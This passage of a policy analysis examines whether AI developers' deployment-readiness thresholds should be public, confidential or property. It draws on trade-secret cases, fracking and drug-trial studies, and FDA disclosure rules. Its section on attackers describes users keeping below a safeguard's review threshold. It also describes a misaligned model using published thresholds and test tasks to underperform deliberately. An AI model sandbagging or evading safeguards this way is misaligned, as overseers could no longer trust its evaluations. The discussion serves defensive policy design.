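By saying "at least," the Court left open what happens when the government gives no assurance. Unredacted frameworks could be filed under the FRONTIER Act without one, so a developer would want an assurance in writing. Under a 2016 amendment, the agency can withhold a document only if it also reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects.

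Two disputes show how these rules work when the secrets are about safety.

#### Waymo

Federal freedom-of-information law doesn't bind states. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, tested California's public records law in January 2022. It had applied to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit to deploy its cars, and someone requested the application. The DMV let Waymo redact it. When the requester challenged the redactions, the DMV told Waymo it would release the text unless a court stopped it.

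Waymo sued to stop California from releasing passages on matters such as how its cars would handle emergencies, how the company analysed collisions, and the conditions in which the cars could drive. Some of this comes very close to a deployment-readiness threshold. Waymo argued that rivals could exploit the information, and that companies would hesitate to invest in California if the state had a record of releasing their trade secrets. In February, a Sacramento judge granted a preliminary injunction that kept the passages secret. The order reflects a provisional view of the case and sets no precedent on whether safety criteria are trade secrets.

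California's public records law incorporates the state's trade-secret privilege, which an owner can claim only if doing so "will not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice." A requester could argue that hiding a rule that exposes the public to serious danger works an injustice. For the invented lab, that argument would be weak if the hidden rule were the exact interval, and stronger if the lab had told the public one thing and done another.

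#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model in March 2019 and let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed its flight-control software. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for the documents behind the 2020 decision so that independent experts could check it. The FAA released them with large redactions under Exemption 4.

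Flyers Rights argued that Boeing couldn't have expected secrecy, because FAA officials had publicly promised to be transparent about the review. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this argument, holding that general commitments to transparency were not a promise to publish a company's confidential technical information. The court also let the FAA withhold some of its own comments, because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. A regulator's assessment of a company's criteria can therefore also be kept secret if releasing it would reveal the criteria.

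The result follows naturally from *Argus Leader*, but it is uncomfortable. The FAA had all the documents, just as the DMV had Waymo's full application. Flyers Rights wanted to check the FAA's work, with good reason, since the FAA had certified the aircraft the first time. If labs filed their AI thresholds confidentially, the public would be in the same position. People would know that an agency had read a lab's rule, but not whether it had understood or objected to it.

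Publishing everything would also leave the regulator with vaguer documents, because developers who expected every filing to reach the public would have reason to write as little as possible. As a compromise, an agency could publish its own conclusions and the grounds for them, and negotiate with the company over how much of the evidence to include. It would have to plan for this from the start, because after *Flyers Rights* a vague promise to be open won't entitle anyone to the details.

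### Should safety information be property at all?

The courts in the cases above assumed that a company can own facts about how dangerous its product is. Some lawyers think legislatures should stop conceding this. Property rights in the United States come mostly from state and federal law, as the Supreme Court noted in *Monsanto*, so lawmakers have some freedom to decide in advance what a trade secret doesn't cover. They have less freedom to cancel a right that companies already hold, as the Massachusetts case shows.

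This view has a precedent in *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), where the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer's right to keep its compounds secret is subject to the state's right to require a fair description of the product. Torruella read the holding narrowly in the tobacco case, as a right to "fair information" rather than to every ingredient. Even on his reading, the 20% limit looks like fair information about a model, though the full set of tasks probably does not.

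Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting information as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a model's catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. Developers could still redact such information to protect public safety or national security. They would submit their redactions to the state attorney general, who could challenge them after giving the company a hearing. Other laws have similar provisions. California exempts certain health and safety data from trade-secret protection, Pennsylvania can require disclosure of safety information about storage tanks even if it is a trade secret, and federal rules on hazardous chemicals let members of the public petition to contest a company's claim of secrecy.

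The usual justification for protecting trade secrets also fits thresholds poorly. Protection encourages companies to invest in useful knowledge by stopping rivals from taking it for free. But a frontier developer in California must have a framework for assessing thresholds whether or not secrecy makes that profitable. And if one lab's rule is better than its competitors', the public benefits when the others copy it.

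Supporters of the property view can reply that good tests cost money to develop, even where the law requires some test. The invented lab might write 60 expert tasks if it could keep them to itself, but only 20 cheap ones if rivals could use them. Congress faced the same problem with pesticides. In 1978 it gave companies ten years' exclusive use of their data on new active ingredients and, for several years after that, required later applicants to offer compensation for using the data. A similar scheme for AI could let a second developer use the first one's tasks for a fee, although the tasks would have to stay out of public view to remain useful as a test. The limit and the interval don't need this protection because they cost almost nothing to write down.

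Hattingh's public-interest exception would be easiest to adopt before companies come to rely on secrecy. In *Monsanto* and the tobacco case, the judges asked what the owner could reasonably have expected when it created or submitted the secret. Hattingh warned in 2025, when SB 53 and the RAISE Act were still bills, that an unqualified right to redact trade secrets would encourage developers to expect secrecy even about severe dangers. Both bills became law without a public-interest exception. A takings claim against a stricter law becomes a little stronger each year that developers redact under these laws without challenge.

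## What rivals and attackers could learn from a disclosed threshold

In practice, developers worry about competitive leakage, the passing of useful knowledge to rivals. Whether a threshold legally qualifies as a trade secret does not determine whether a rival could use it. How much a developer could lose depends on how the document gets out and which part of it a rival reads.

### How a threshold could get out

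Rivals and attackers are most certain to learn a threshold if the law requires its publication. If the invented lab has to put its one-page threshold on a website, every competitor can read it that day. A confidential filing prevents this, but outsiders could still learn the threshold in four less certain ways. Someone could request the page under a public-records law, hackers could steal it, the agency could share it with another office that guards it less carefully, or an official who has read it could take a job with a rival.

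A federal agency's promise of confidentiality gives the lab good legal protection against records requests, though state laws vary. Sharing is harder to control because each additional office that holds the page adds to the risk of a leak. If twenty offices hold it and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. Hackers also have more reason to attack an agency that holds every developer's filings than one that holds a single company's.

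Officials who change jobs mostly take what they remember. They could easily remember "20%, exact interval", but hardly any could reproduce 60 expert-written tasks. A rival can also hire the lab's own evaluators, who know how the tests work and why the lab chose them, so a few departing officials probably add little to the existing leakage. Unredacted AI filings are too new for anyone to know how often they will leak by any of these routes.

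### What each part is worth

| What leaks | What a rival gains | Effect if every developer had it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The 60 tasks | A test set that cost $180,000 to write | Better testing, unless developers train their models on the tasks |
| The 20% limit | Knowledge of how much risk the lab accepts | Pressure to match it, whether it is strict or lax |
| The exact 95% interval | Knowledge of how the lab treats doubtful results | A sounder method that costs nothing to copy |
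| The executive's name and power | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| A new set of tasks or a revised limit | A hint about an unreleased model | Possibly a race to match that model |
| A test result filed before release | A guess at the release date | Possibly a rush to launch first |

The last two rows are the most commercially sensitive, and neither is part of the written threshold. A rule that stays the same each year reveals how cautious the lab is but very little about its products. If the lab suddenly files 60 new tasks for a skill that no public model has, a rival can guess that it is working on a model with that skill. Charnock and colleagues raise a similar concern about the models that companies use internally. They warn that competitors could use details of a model's family to learn about a new training run well before release.

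A rival could learn even more from the results than from the rule. Under its strictest calculation, the lab can release a model only if it succeeds on at most 5 of the 60 tasks. A rival that learned the latest model had succeeded on 12 would know that a launch was unlikely until the lab changed something. If the score was 3, the rival might bring its own launch forward. A regulator that wants to limit leakage could therefore collect the rule early and either guard the results more closely or collect them later.

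### When the lab's loss is everyone's loss

Leaked test tasks can hurt a company and still benefit the public. If a rival copies the tasks, the lab loses a head start, but both companies now test for the same dangers and only one had to develop the tests. The public loses only if labs respond by writing fewer or worse tests, or if developers train on the tasks until a good score is no longer evidence of safety.

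Copying could also lower standards. Suppose the rival uses the exact interval too, and its new model succeeds on 8 tasks, so it must hold the model back under its own rule. It then learns that the market leader compares only the observed rate with 20% and would release a model that succeeded on as many as 11. Anyone at the rival who wants to launch can now argue that the leader would already have done so, and that one more such model would hardly change the total danger. Charnock and colleagues call these "marginal risk arguments", and worry that disclosures about internal governance would let developers justify their own practices by pointing to weaker ones elsewhere.

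Disclosure could also push standards up. A rival that can't see the leader's rule has to guess, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to guess that everyone else is lax. If the leader actually uses the strict interval, publishing it removes that excuse for lower standards. The effect of disclosure therefore depends partly on whether companies' real standards are stricter or looser than their competitors imagine, which nobody outside the companies currently knows.

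Fear of a race to the bottom is a better argument against publication than against confidential filing, since rivals can't lower their standards to match a rule they have never seen. Confidentiality also keeps rivals from copying a good rule, but a regulator could partly make up for this by recommending the best statistical methods it has seen without naming the companies that use them.

### What gas drillers learned from each other

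Gas companies made the same complaint about disclosing their fracking recipes, the mixes of water, sand and chemicals they pump into shale at high pressure to get gas out. Each operator used to keep its recipe secret. From February 2011, Pennsylvania made operators report their recipes to the state's environmental regulator, and in April 2012 it made them publish the recipes on a website called FracFocus. Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018), in *Learning by Viewing?*, used data on 4,862 wells to find out whether rivals learned from these disclosures.

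The researchers recorded each well's recipe, its output and the date the recipe went online. Operators uploaded recipes after very different delays, so a company drilling a new well could see only some of its rivals' recent recipes. The researchers scored how closely each new recipe resembled those of the more productive companies, with separate scores for visible and hidden recipes. Doubling the score for visible recipes (strictly, one plus the score) was associated with 7.6% more gas per foot of well in the first six months. Resemblance to hidden recipes had no detectable effect.

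That contrast is the strongest part of the study, because if the whole industry had just been converging on better chemistry, resembling a good recipe should have helped whether or not the driller could see it. For an otherwise average well drilled by one operator in the northeast of the state, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of resemblance to good recipes the operator could see raised predicted output by 29%.

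Fetter and colleagues also found that operators experimented less after publication became compulsory. Experimental wells, defined as those whose recipe didn't fit any cluster among the previous 1,000 wells, fell from 6.6% of the total to 3.8%. The drop was especially large among the most productive operators, whose experiments rivals copied most. This evidence is weaker because it compares two periods, and a maturing industry might experiment less anyway, though the researchers saw no strong downward trend before the rule changed. They left open whether the public gained or lost overall. As for benefits, IESE Business School (2024) describes research in which disclosure rules and public pressure helped make surface water up to 14% cleaner.

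This applies to some AI disclosures more than others. A fracking recipe is an input to production, and rivals could already look up how much gas each well produced, so they could see which recipes worked. A deployment-readiness threshold describes how a lab judges a model, not how it builds one. Fetter and colleagues similarly note that disclosure rules often cover performance, such as restaurant hygiene, and that such rules are unlikely to reveal much about production. The 20% limit is close to a hygiene standard, while a new way of drawing out a model's hidden abilities, or the design of a safeguard, is closer to a recipe.

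Pennsylvania's rules also let operators withhold chemicals they considered proprietary, but rivals still learned from the rest. The right to black out a few figures may therefore protect a developer less than it expects if the surrounding text is informative.

The 14 months when operators filed their recipes but didn't have to publish them come closest to a test of confidential filing. Rivals could subscribe to a state database, where some reports took 18 months or more to appear, or book an appointment three to four weeks ahead and read about 25 documents in a day. Rivals got no detectable benefit from hidden recipes, which suggests that they learned little from filing alone. The test isn't clean, because the hidden group also included recipes from before the filing rule and recipes that operators were slow to upload after the 14 months ended.

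The unpublished recipes were also protected mostly by the inconvenience of collecting them. The researchers obtained them partly through requests under Pennsylvania's Right-to-Know law, and their assistants then spent about 1,800 hours typing in the data. A rival that wanted one page about one lab's threshold would not have to do that much work, so an AI regulator would need real legal confidentiality.

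Contractors seem to have spread more knowledge than the website did. On a scale from 0 to 1, wells drilled by different operators were only 0.009 to 0.013 more alike when the later driller could see the earlier recipe, but 0.101 more alike when both operators had used the same fracturing contractor. Some of that similarity probably comes from contractors reusing their favourite mixtures rather than passing on secrets. Still, a firm that writes tests for several AI labs is in a similar position, as would be an independent verification organization that assessed competing developers under the FRONTIER Act. A legislature worried about leakage should watch these private assessors at least as closely as government staff.

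### What drug companies learned from failed trials

Drug companies learn from each other's failures. In 2018 Incyte announced that its cancer drug epacadostat, which blocks an enzyme called IDO, had failed. NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug, citing Incyte's failure, and Bristol-Myers halted three trials of another IDO drug.

Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, measured how common such reactions are. He followed about 10,600 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. He compared projects whose competitors had just failed with projects of similar age for the same disease that had received no such news. In the two quarters after a rival's failure, a company was 109% more likely to drop its own project if the two drugs treated the same disease in the same way. The increase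 was 17% if the drugs worked in the same way but treated different diseases, and there was no change on average if they treated the same disease in different ways.

The companies were therefore treating a failure mainly as evidence about the science. If they had cared most about market share, losing a rival would have encouraged them to continue. Companies dropped only about 1.2% of projects in an average quarter, so the absolute numbers are smaller than "109%" suggests. Even so, Krieger estimated that learning from rivals' failures redirected more than $2 billion of research spending.

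Learning of this kind saves money and may spare patients a hopeless trial. An AI developer that heard a rival's training method had produced a deceptive model might similarly avoid that method. But companies can also react to information that doesn't help them. In a later study summarised by Cambridge Judge Business School, news from rivals' phase I and II projects influenced which drugs a firm chose to develop but did not improve those drugs' chances of success. Their chances improved significantly only when a rival had successfully completed phase II.

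These firms learned a competitor's result but not the standard by which it had decided to stop, so Krieger's findings apply better to the test scores an AI lab might file than to its 20% limit. The findings do suggest that a small leak could be enough to affect rivals' plans. Drug companies often announce a halt in a press release with little explanation, and the full data may take years to appear or never appear, yet competitors reacted most strongly within about six months. A leaked sentence saying that the lab had held back a model after 12 successes in 60 might affect its rivals just as quickly.

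For diseases with few competing projects, however, companies became more likely to continue their own projects when a rival using a different technology dropped out. Frontier AI also has few competitors, so news of a leader's delay might encourage the others to press ahead.

The companies in Krieger's study got their news from press releases, financial filings and trial registries, and the Pennsylvania drillers who benefited read their rivals' recipes on a public website. Both studies therefore show what competitors do with information once they have it. A confidential filing is meant to keep them from getting it, and neither study is evidence that such filings leak.

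### What the industry objects to, and some remedies

The AI industry raised the leakage objection against the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that circulated in the US Congress in June 2026, the month before the FRONTIER Act. According to a summary from Rep. Obernolte's office, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a framework covering risk thresholds and deployment decisions, with redactions allowed for trade secrets and security. Auditors would send their results to the Commerce Department's CAISI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the audit rules.

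NetChoice, a technology industry group, called the draft "a great start" but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements, which it said "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". AI safety groups favoured the outside audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

NetChoice's statement doesn't explain how the secrets would leak. Since the draft let developers redact what they published, the objection makes most sense as a worry about leaks from auditors and agencies. That worry is legitimate, given how much Pennsylvania's contractors seem to have carried between companies. But "entrepreneurs" is a stretch as a description of the companies that would be audited. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, describes the audits as a duty of large frontier developers,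 which have more than half a billion dollars in revenue.

Anthropic redacted METR's evidence because it could help other labs go faster. That is a strong reason to withhold research methods from the public, but a much weaker reason to withhold the 20% limit, which would speed up other labs only if it persuaded them to be less careful.

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, and they suggest a remedy for each. Their proposals concern models in internal use, but most would work for thresholds too:

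- Where the timing is sensitive, a developer could tell auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay. For the invented lab, this would protect the release date.
- Where the detail is sensitive, it could publish a summary or a relative figure. A company could report how much its computing power had grown, for instance, without giving the number of chips.
- Where even a summary would reveal too much or feed a race, it could disclose only to regulators, or to outside experts under a confidentiality agreement.
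- It could send the most sensitive documents by encrypted transfer or through the secure document systems that auditors already use in other industries.

As evidence that this is practical, Charnock and colleagues mostly cite information that AI companies have already chosen to disclose. That shows some disclosure is tolerable, but companies naturally volunteer what harms them least, and the paper doesn't measure how much information leaks under any of these arrangements. Delaying disclosure also doesn't hide a lax standard, which will be just as embarrassing later. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidentiality can limit the damage to a company's public reputation but can't stop a regulator from finding its practices inadequate. A company that fears that finding is objecting to oversight, and encryption won't resolve that objection.

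### What attackers could learn

Some details would help people who want to misuse a model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Describing alignment practices will generally not expose a specific weakness, but describing a particular monitoring system or classifier, or how the developer tests it, might.

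By that standard, most of the invented lab's page is harmless. An attacker gains nothing from the exact interval, and very little from knowing that the lab tolerates success on up to 20% of its tasks. The tasks themselves are more sensitive because they show which dangerous projects the lab's experts consider realistic, and perhaps which ones they overlooked. Safeguard criteria can be even more sensitive. If a developer reviews an account only once suspicious activity reaches a certain level, a user who knew that level could stay below it. Attackers can discover some of this by trial and error, but they risk getting caught.

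A model could also exploit the information. Charnock and colleagues mention that misaligned models, as well as human adversaries, might use details of safeguards to evade them. Developers train models on public text, which could include published thresholds. A model inclined to underperform on purpose could then use the threshold to determine how badly to perform, and if the 60 tasks were also public, it could recognise the test. This is speculative, but it is a reason to keep test tasks out of public view even if no competitor would want them.

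Secrecy also creates a security risk, because outsiders can't report weaknesses in safeguards they have never seen. Charnock and colleagues cite David Rein, a METR researcher who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could fix them because it had given him access. The security argument therefore supports choosing carefully who sees a safeguard, but not hiding it from everyone outside the company.

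A regulator could also avoid holding the most dangerous details. The lab could file its limit, its interval and its sign-off procedure, and have officials read the tasks and detection rules on the lab's premises. Illinois lets developers impose the same condition on their auditors. Hackers who broke into the agency could then learn how the lab judges its test results without obtaining the tasks or detection rules.

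## How drug regulators receive and protect companies' criteria

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected drug companies' test plans, success criteria and results for decades, mostly in confidence. Its record is probably the best available evidence on whether a regulator can hold such material safely. But the comparison with AI is limited because the FDA itself decides whether a drug is good enough to sell.

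### One drug's path through the FDA

Lykos Therapeutics tested the psychedelic drug MDMA alongside talking therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder. The drug is a convenient example because its developers were unusually open and the FDA later published its letter rejecting it.

Before a company tests a new drug on people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application. The application includes the protocol, which sets out who may take part, what they receive and what the researchers will measure. The company then waits 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Availability for public disclosure of data and information in an IND* (2014) bars the FDA from revealing that the application exists unless someone has already made its existence public.

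The protocol for a late-stage trial names a primary endpoint, the measurement that determines whether the trial succeeds. For MDMA, it was the change over 18 weeks in a severity score based on a structured interview. A statistical analysis plan then specifies how to calculate the result, including how to account for chance and for patients who drop out. Statisticians normally finish the plan before they learn which patients received the drug.

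A company can also ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the FDA reviews a trial's design before the trial starts and aims to reply within 45 days. If the FDA and the company agree in writing, the FDA can't withdraw unless a substantial scientific issue, essential to judging the drug, emerges after testing begins. It used that exception in 2013 to withdraw from its agreement with Amarin, which makes a purified fish-oil drug, because it had come to doubt that lowering certain blood fats prevents heart attacks. The MDMA programme got its agreement in 2017.

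Both MDMA trials met the primary endpoint. In the first, severity scores fell by 24.4 points with the drug and 13.9 with placebo. In the second, they fell by 23.7 and 14.8. Lykos then filed a full application. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Applications for FDA Approval to Market a New Drug* (2016) requires an application to report every investigation the company sponsored, in enough detail for a "knowledgeable judgment" about approval. The FDA also gets data on individual patients, so its statisticians can rerun the analysis.

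In August 2024 the FDA turned down MDMA and asked for another large trial. Its reviewers had worried that most participants could tell whether they had taken the drug, which might have affected their scores. They also criticised the researchers for not recording effects such as euphoria, which would have helped the agency judge the risk of abuse. The special protocol assessment had covered the trials' design but not whether the results would be convincing enough.

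| What the FDA receives | When | Closest match on the invented lab's page | When the public usually sees it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol with primary endpoint | Before the trial | The 60 tasks and the 20% limit | The endpoint, around the start of the trial |
| Statistical analysis plan | Usually before the results | The exact 95% interval | With the posted results, perhaps redacted |
| Request for a special protocol assessment | Before the trial | A request to approve the whole page in advance | If the company announces it |
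| Full application | After the trials | Every test result, including failures | In part, after approval |

US law requires companies to enter most trials after the earliest phase in a public registry and name the primary endpoint. This requirement has measurably affected the results they report. It also lets a rival read the drug company's equivalent of the 20% limit before anyone knows whether the drug has met it. For trials completed since early 2017, companies must also post the protocol and statistical plan with the results, though they may redact trade secrets.

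Drug companies can disclose their success criteria without much harm partly because their products are protected by patents and by periods in which the FDA may not approve copies. AI developers have much less protection of this kind, though their success criteria reveal little about how they build models.

### Why the criterion comes before the data

Suppose a drug does nothing, and a test of any one outcome has a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. If the company measures ten unrelated outcomes and picks the best afterwards, its chance of having a benefit to report rises to about 22%. Naming one outcome in advance keeps the chance at 2.5%.

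The invented lab could fool itself in the same way. Suppose its model's true success rate on hazardous tasks is exactly 20%, so it should fail a "fewer than 20%" rule. Under the lab's strictest calculation, which allows at most 5 successes in 60, the model would still pass about 1.2% of the time. If the lab compared only the observed rate with 20%, the model would pass about 45% of the time. A lab that chooses the calculation after seeing the score can always choose the laxest one, so its real error rate is about 45%, even if its staff believe they are being cautious.

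Repeated testing has a similar effect. If the lab kept the strictest rule but tried up to ten fresh sets of 60 tasks, stopping when the model passed, the chance of a false pass would rise from 1.2% to about 11%. The FDA guards against this by requiring companies to submit every investigation. For the same protection, an AI regulator would need the lab to file its criteria before the decisive test and then report every run, including failed ones.

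Fixing a test in advance is harder for AI than for drugs. Developers test a model repeatedly while they train it, so they often have a good idea of the score before the final run, and they sometimes have good reason to replace an old test. Drug companies also amend protocols during trials, but they have to send the amendments to the FDA, which can ask whether anyone had seen the results before the change. A dated filing from the lab would let regulators make the same check. For example, if the lab switched from the exact interval to the observed rate the day after a model scored 6 out of 60, an official would see both dates.

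### The company's decision and the regulator's decision

Like every drug company, Lykos had to decide whether to continue after its early trials. These decisions depend on the early results, the cost of the next trial and the likely sales. The FDA doesn't generally ask what result would have made a company stop, and the company can keep its minimum standard for continuing a programme to itself. The FDA may see rules in a protocol for ending a trial early if patients come to harm, and a company that withdraws its trial application for safety reasons must tell the agency why.

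Drug approval depends on a standard separate from companies' private criteria. Congress requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the FDA decides what that means. According to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*, the agency under Commissioner Marty Makary cut the default number of pivotal trials, the ones on which an approval rests, from two to one. The FDA could make this change without knowing or changing any company's criteria.

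The comparison with AI is weakest here because no US agency approves models. A deployment-readiness threshold is a private decision to go ahead, like a drug company's, but in the United States it is usually also the last standard a model has to meet. An opponent of compulsory disclosure can fairly say that the FDA's example supports giving a regulator its own standard, but gives no reason for the regulator to read the company's. A supporter can answer that until lawmakers write such a standard, the company's is the only one to check. The supporter has the better argument under laws like California's SB 53, which require developers to follow standards they choose themselves. That argument would be somewhat weaker if Congress created an approval standard for AI, though the agency would still need the developer's measurement rule to interpret its results.

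A drug application must also include specifications for the drug's quality, which are a closer match to an AI developer's thresholds. The Code of Federal Regulations defines specifications as "tests, analytical procedures, and acceptance criteria". Acceptance criteria are "numerical limits, ranges, or other criteria" for those tests, so a promise that the tablets will be "sufficiently pure" would not be enough. The company proposes the specifications, the FDA reviews them, and the company tests each batch against them before releasing it. If the company later wants to relax a limit, it generally needs the FDA's approval first, whereas SB 53 lets an AI developer change its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later.

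The FDA already holds thousands of release criteria written by drug companies, along with the rules for measuring them. Its job is easier than an AI regulator's would be, because batches of a drug should be nearly identical, while each new AI model is supposed to differ from the last. But the criteria show that companies can write down exact limits and test methods and give them to a regulator without losing their business.

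### What the FDA keeps secret, and for how long

Section 20.61 of the FDA's regulations bars the agency from releasing trade secrets and confidential commercial information to the public. A trade secret is a commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that is used to make a product and has a "direct relationship" to production. Confidential commercial information is broader and covers valuable business information of a type that companies customarily hold in strict confidence. The invented lab's 20% limit would not be a trade secret, because nobody uses it to make the model, but it could well be confidential commercial information.

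The section also covers requests for a company's documents. The company can mark documents as confidential when it submits them, and the marking lasts ten years. If the FDA thinks it may have to release a marked document, it notifies the company, which has 10 working days to object. If the FDA disagrees with the objection, it gives the company five working days' warning before release, so the company has time to ask a court to intervene. If the requester sues, the company has to join the case and defend the document's confidentiality itself, or risk losing it. Officials in other agencies who receive the documents are under the same restrictions as FDA staff.

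Congress could copy most of this into the FRONTIER Act, which has no comparable procedure for the unredacted frameworks it would collect. Making the company defend its own redactions in court would be particularly useful to a small agency.

Section 314.430 also makes disclosure depend on whether a drug has been approved. Before approval, the FDA may not release data from an application, even if the public knows the application exists, according to *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026) by the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group that wants more openness. An exception, already in the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), lets the commissioner disclose a summary of selected safety and effectiveness data for public discussion, for instance at a meeting of outside advisers. After approval, the public can get summaries of the safety and effectiveness data, but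 manufacturing methods and quality-control procedures normally stay secret, which makes the batch specifications among the best-protected parts of the file.

### Drug master files

A drug company often buys its active ingredient from a supplier that won't reveal its manufacturing process. The FDA needs that information to judge the drug, so it lets the supplier send it directly in a drug master file. The supplier gives its customer a letter authorising the FDA to consult the file when it reviews the customer's application. If the FDA finds a problem, it sends the details to the supplier and tells the customer only that a problem exists. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the usual confidentiality rules govern what the FDA can disclose from the file, even to the authorised customer.

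AI developers have a similar problem when they license tests from contractors under agreements that forbid sharing them. With a master file, the contractor could send the 60 tasks to the regulator, and the lab's filing could refer to them. The contractor could also run the test itself and keep the tasks from the lab, which would stop the lab from training its model on them, deliberately or by accident. One file could serve several labs, so officials would only have to study the tasks once.

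Under this arrangement, the lab would rely on a test it couldn't fully inspect, and only the contractor and the regulator could notice if the tasks were poor. The FDA reviews a master file when an application refers to it, rather than approving the file separately. An AI regulator would have to review the tasks at least as carefully for the scheme to be worthwhile.

### The rejection letters

When the FDA can't approve a drug, it sends the company a complete response letter, which usually lists everything wrong with the application. These letters show how the FDA applies its standard. For many years the agency published them only for drugs it later approved, if at all. CSPI notes that the FDA used to say it would have to change its regulations to release letters for unapproved drugs, because a letter reveals that an application exists.

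Companies were therefore free to describe their own rejections. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and his FDA colleagues compared 61 rejection letters with the companies' announcements. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* reports that the announcements included 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons, or about 14%. According to Bloomberg (2025), companies announced nothing for almost one rejection in five.

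The FDA began to publish the letters in bulk in July 2025. Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that most of the first 200 or so were already public. The real change came that September, when the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications, including the one to Lykos, and promised to publish new letters promptly.

The FDA's approach to redacting complete response letters (CRLs) would suit AI thresholds quite well, because it generally lets readers see the standard and how a drug missed it without revealing how to make the drug. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Makes Good on Promise to Publish CRLs for Unapproved Drugs* (2025) found that the FDA had heavily redacted what the letters said about product quality and about laboratory and animal studies, sometimes removing whole sections. But it had generally left its criticisms of the clinical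 trials readable, including failures to meet an endpoint and its advice on what to do next.

An unnamed drug company objected even to this, and in April 2026 the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on its behalf. Dickos and Butler (2026) report in *CRL Release Update* that the petition found at least 36 of 127 letters had revealed applications nobody had publicly acknowledged, contrary to the FDA's own rules. The company argued that rivals could use the letters to take shortcuts another company had paid for. It asked, at a minimum, for the notice that companies already get under section 20.61 when someone requests their documents. Dickos and Butler note that the petition did not specifically accuse the FDA of releasing a trade secret.

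The FDA suspended publication of its drug rejection letters that month without announcing it. Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters* reports that the agency posted another batch on 10 July, days after the government confirmed the pause, and it soon said that publication would continue. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the letters had apparently stopped again by 12 November. Before he left, Makary, who championed the policy, asked Congress for explicit authority to release the letters. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* describes a planned rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential.

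Scott Gottlieb, an earlier FDA commissioner, had also wanted to publish the letters. He later said he didn't because redacting them would have taken too many people, not because of industry objections. A legislature that wants an AI regulator to publish its decisions should therefore require this in the statute and fund the work.

### Europe puts the burden on the company

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes more. Under Policy 0070, adopted in 2014, it puts companies' clinical reports, including the trial protocol and statistical methods, online once the decision on a drug is final. Companies can propose redactions, but the EMA decides. About 0.01% of the 1.3 million pages published in the first year had redactions for commercial confidentiality. The agency suspended most of this work in late 2018, when Brexit forced it to move from London to Amsterdam, and restarted it more widely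 in 2023.

People can also request documents under the EU's general access law. *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020) settled how much a company must prove to stop a release. Another drug company had asked for the clinical study report on Translarna, PTC's treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EMA agreed to release it after removing some details, such as PTC's discussions with the FDA about trial design. PTC wanted the whole report withheld, arguing that such reports should be presumed confidential.

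The EU's Court of Justice ruled against PTC, holding that the EMA did not have to presume that the company's documents were confidential. A company that wants a passage withheld must explain specifically how releasing it would harm the company's commercial interests, and the harm must be reasonably foreseeable, not just hypothetical. The court's adviser, Advocate General Hogan, had recommended the opposite result, so the question was close.

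*Argus Leader* moved US law the other way by dropping the requirement to show competitive harm. Under *PTC*, the invented lab would have to explain how a rival could use the information, which would be difficult for its 20% limit but easy for the 60 tasks. *PTC* may not fully apply to thresholds filed with the EU's AI Office. EU courts presume that some kinds of file, such as those from merger investigations, are confidential, and the Commission could argue that AI filings should be treated the same way.

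Some American reformers want the FDA to follow European practice by making companies justify each redaction by page and line, according to *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026). They also propose that the FDA publish a short, neutral summary when redactions make a letter unreadable.

### Predicted harm and actual leaks

Drug companies have long predicted harm from publication. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that when the FDA first proposed releasing its rejection letters in 2010, Bausch+Lomb warned that revealing clinical trial designs could jeopardise innovative research. GSK supported the idea as long as the FDA kept protecting details whose release would cause substantial competitive harm.

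There is still little evidence either way. Some companies have complained about particular letters. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that Capricor had no warning before its letter appeared and accused the FDA of misinterpreting its data. No case of a rival profiting has been documented in connection with these complaints, but one could hardly have appeared yet, because a competitor's drug takes years to reach the market. Rivals are likely learning something from the letters, since Krieger found that companies respond quickly to rivals' failures. The petitioners call such learning freeriding, while the FDA lists it among the benefits. Analysts told BioSpace that companies now describe their rejections more fully, though nobody had measured the change. One consultant expected companies and the FDA to write differently because the public would be reading, which could make their writing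 clearer or vaguer.

Regulators' own staff have also misused companies' confidential information. Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist, used the agency's confidential records to trade drug companies' shares before it announced its decisions, and made more than $3.7 million before his arrest in 2011. He traded on approvals and rejections rather than success criteria. An official who knew that a leading AI lab's next model had failed its release test could make money in the same way.

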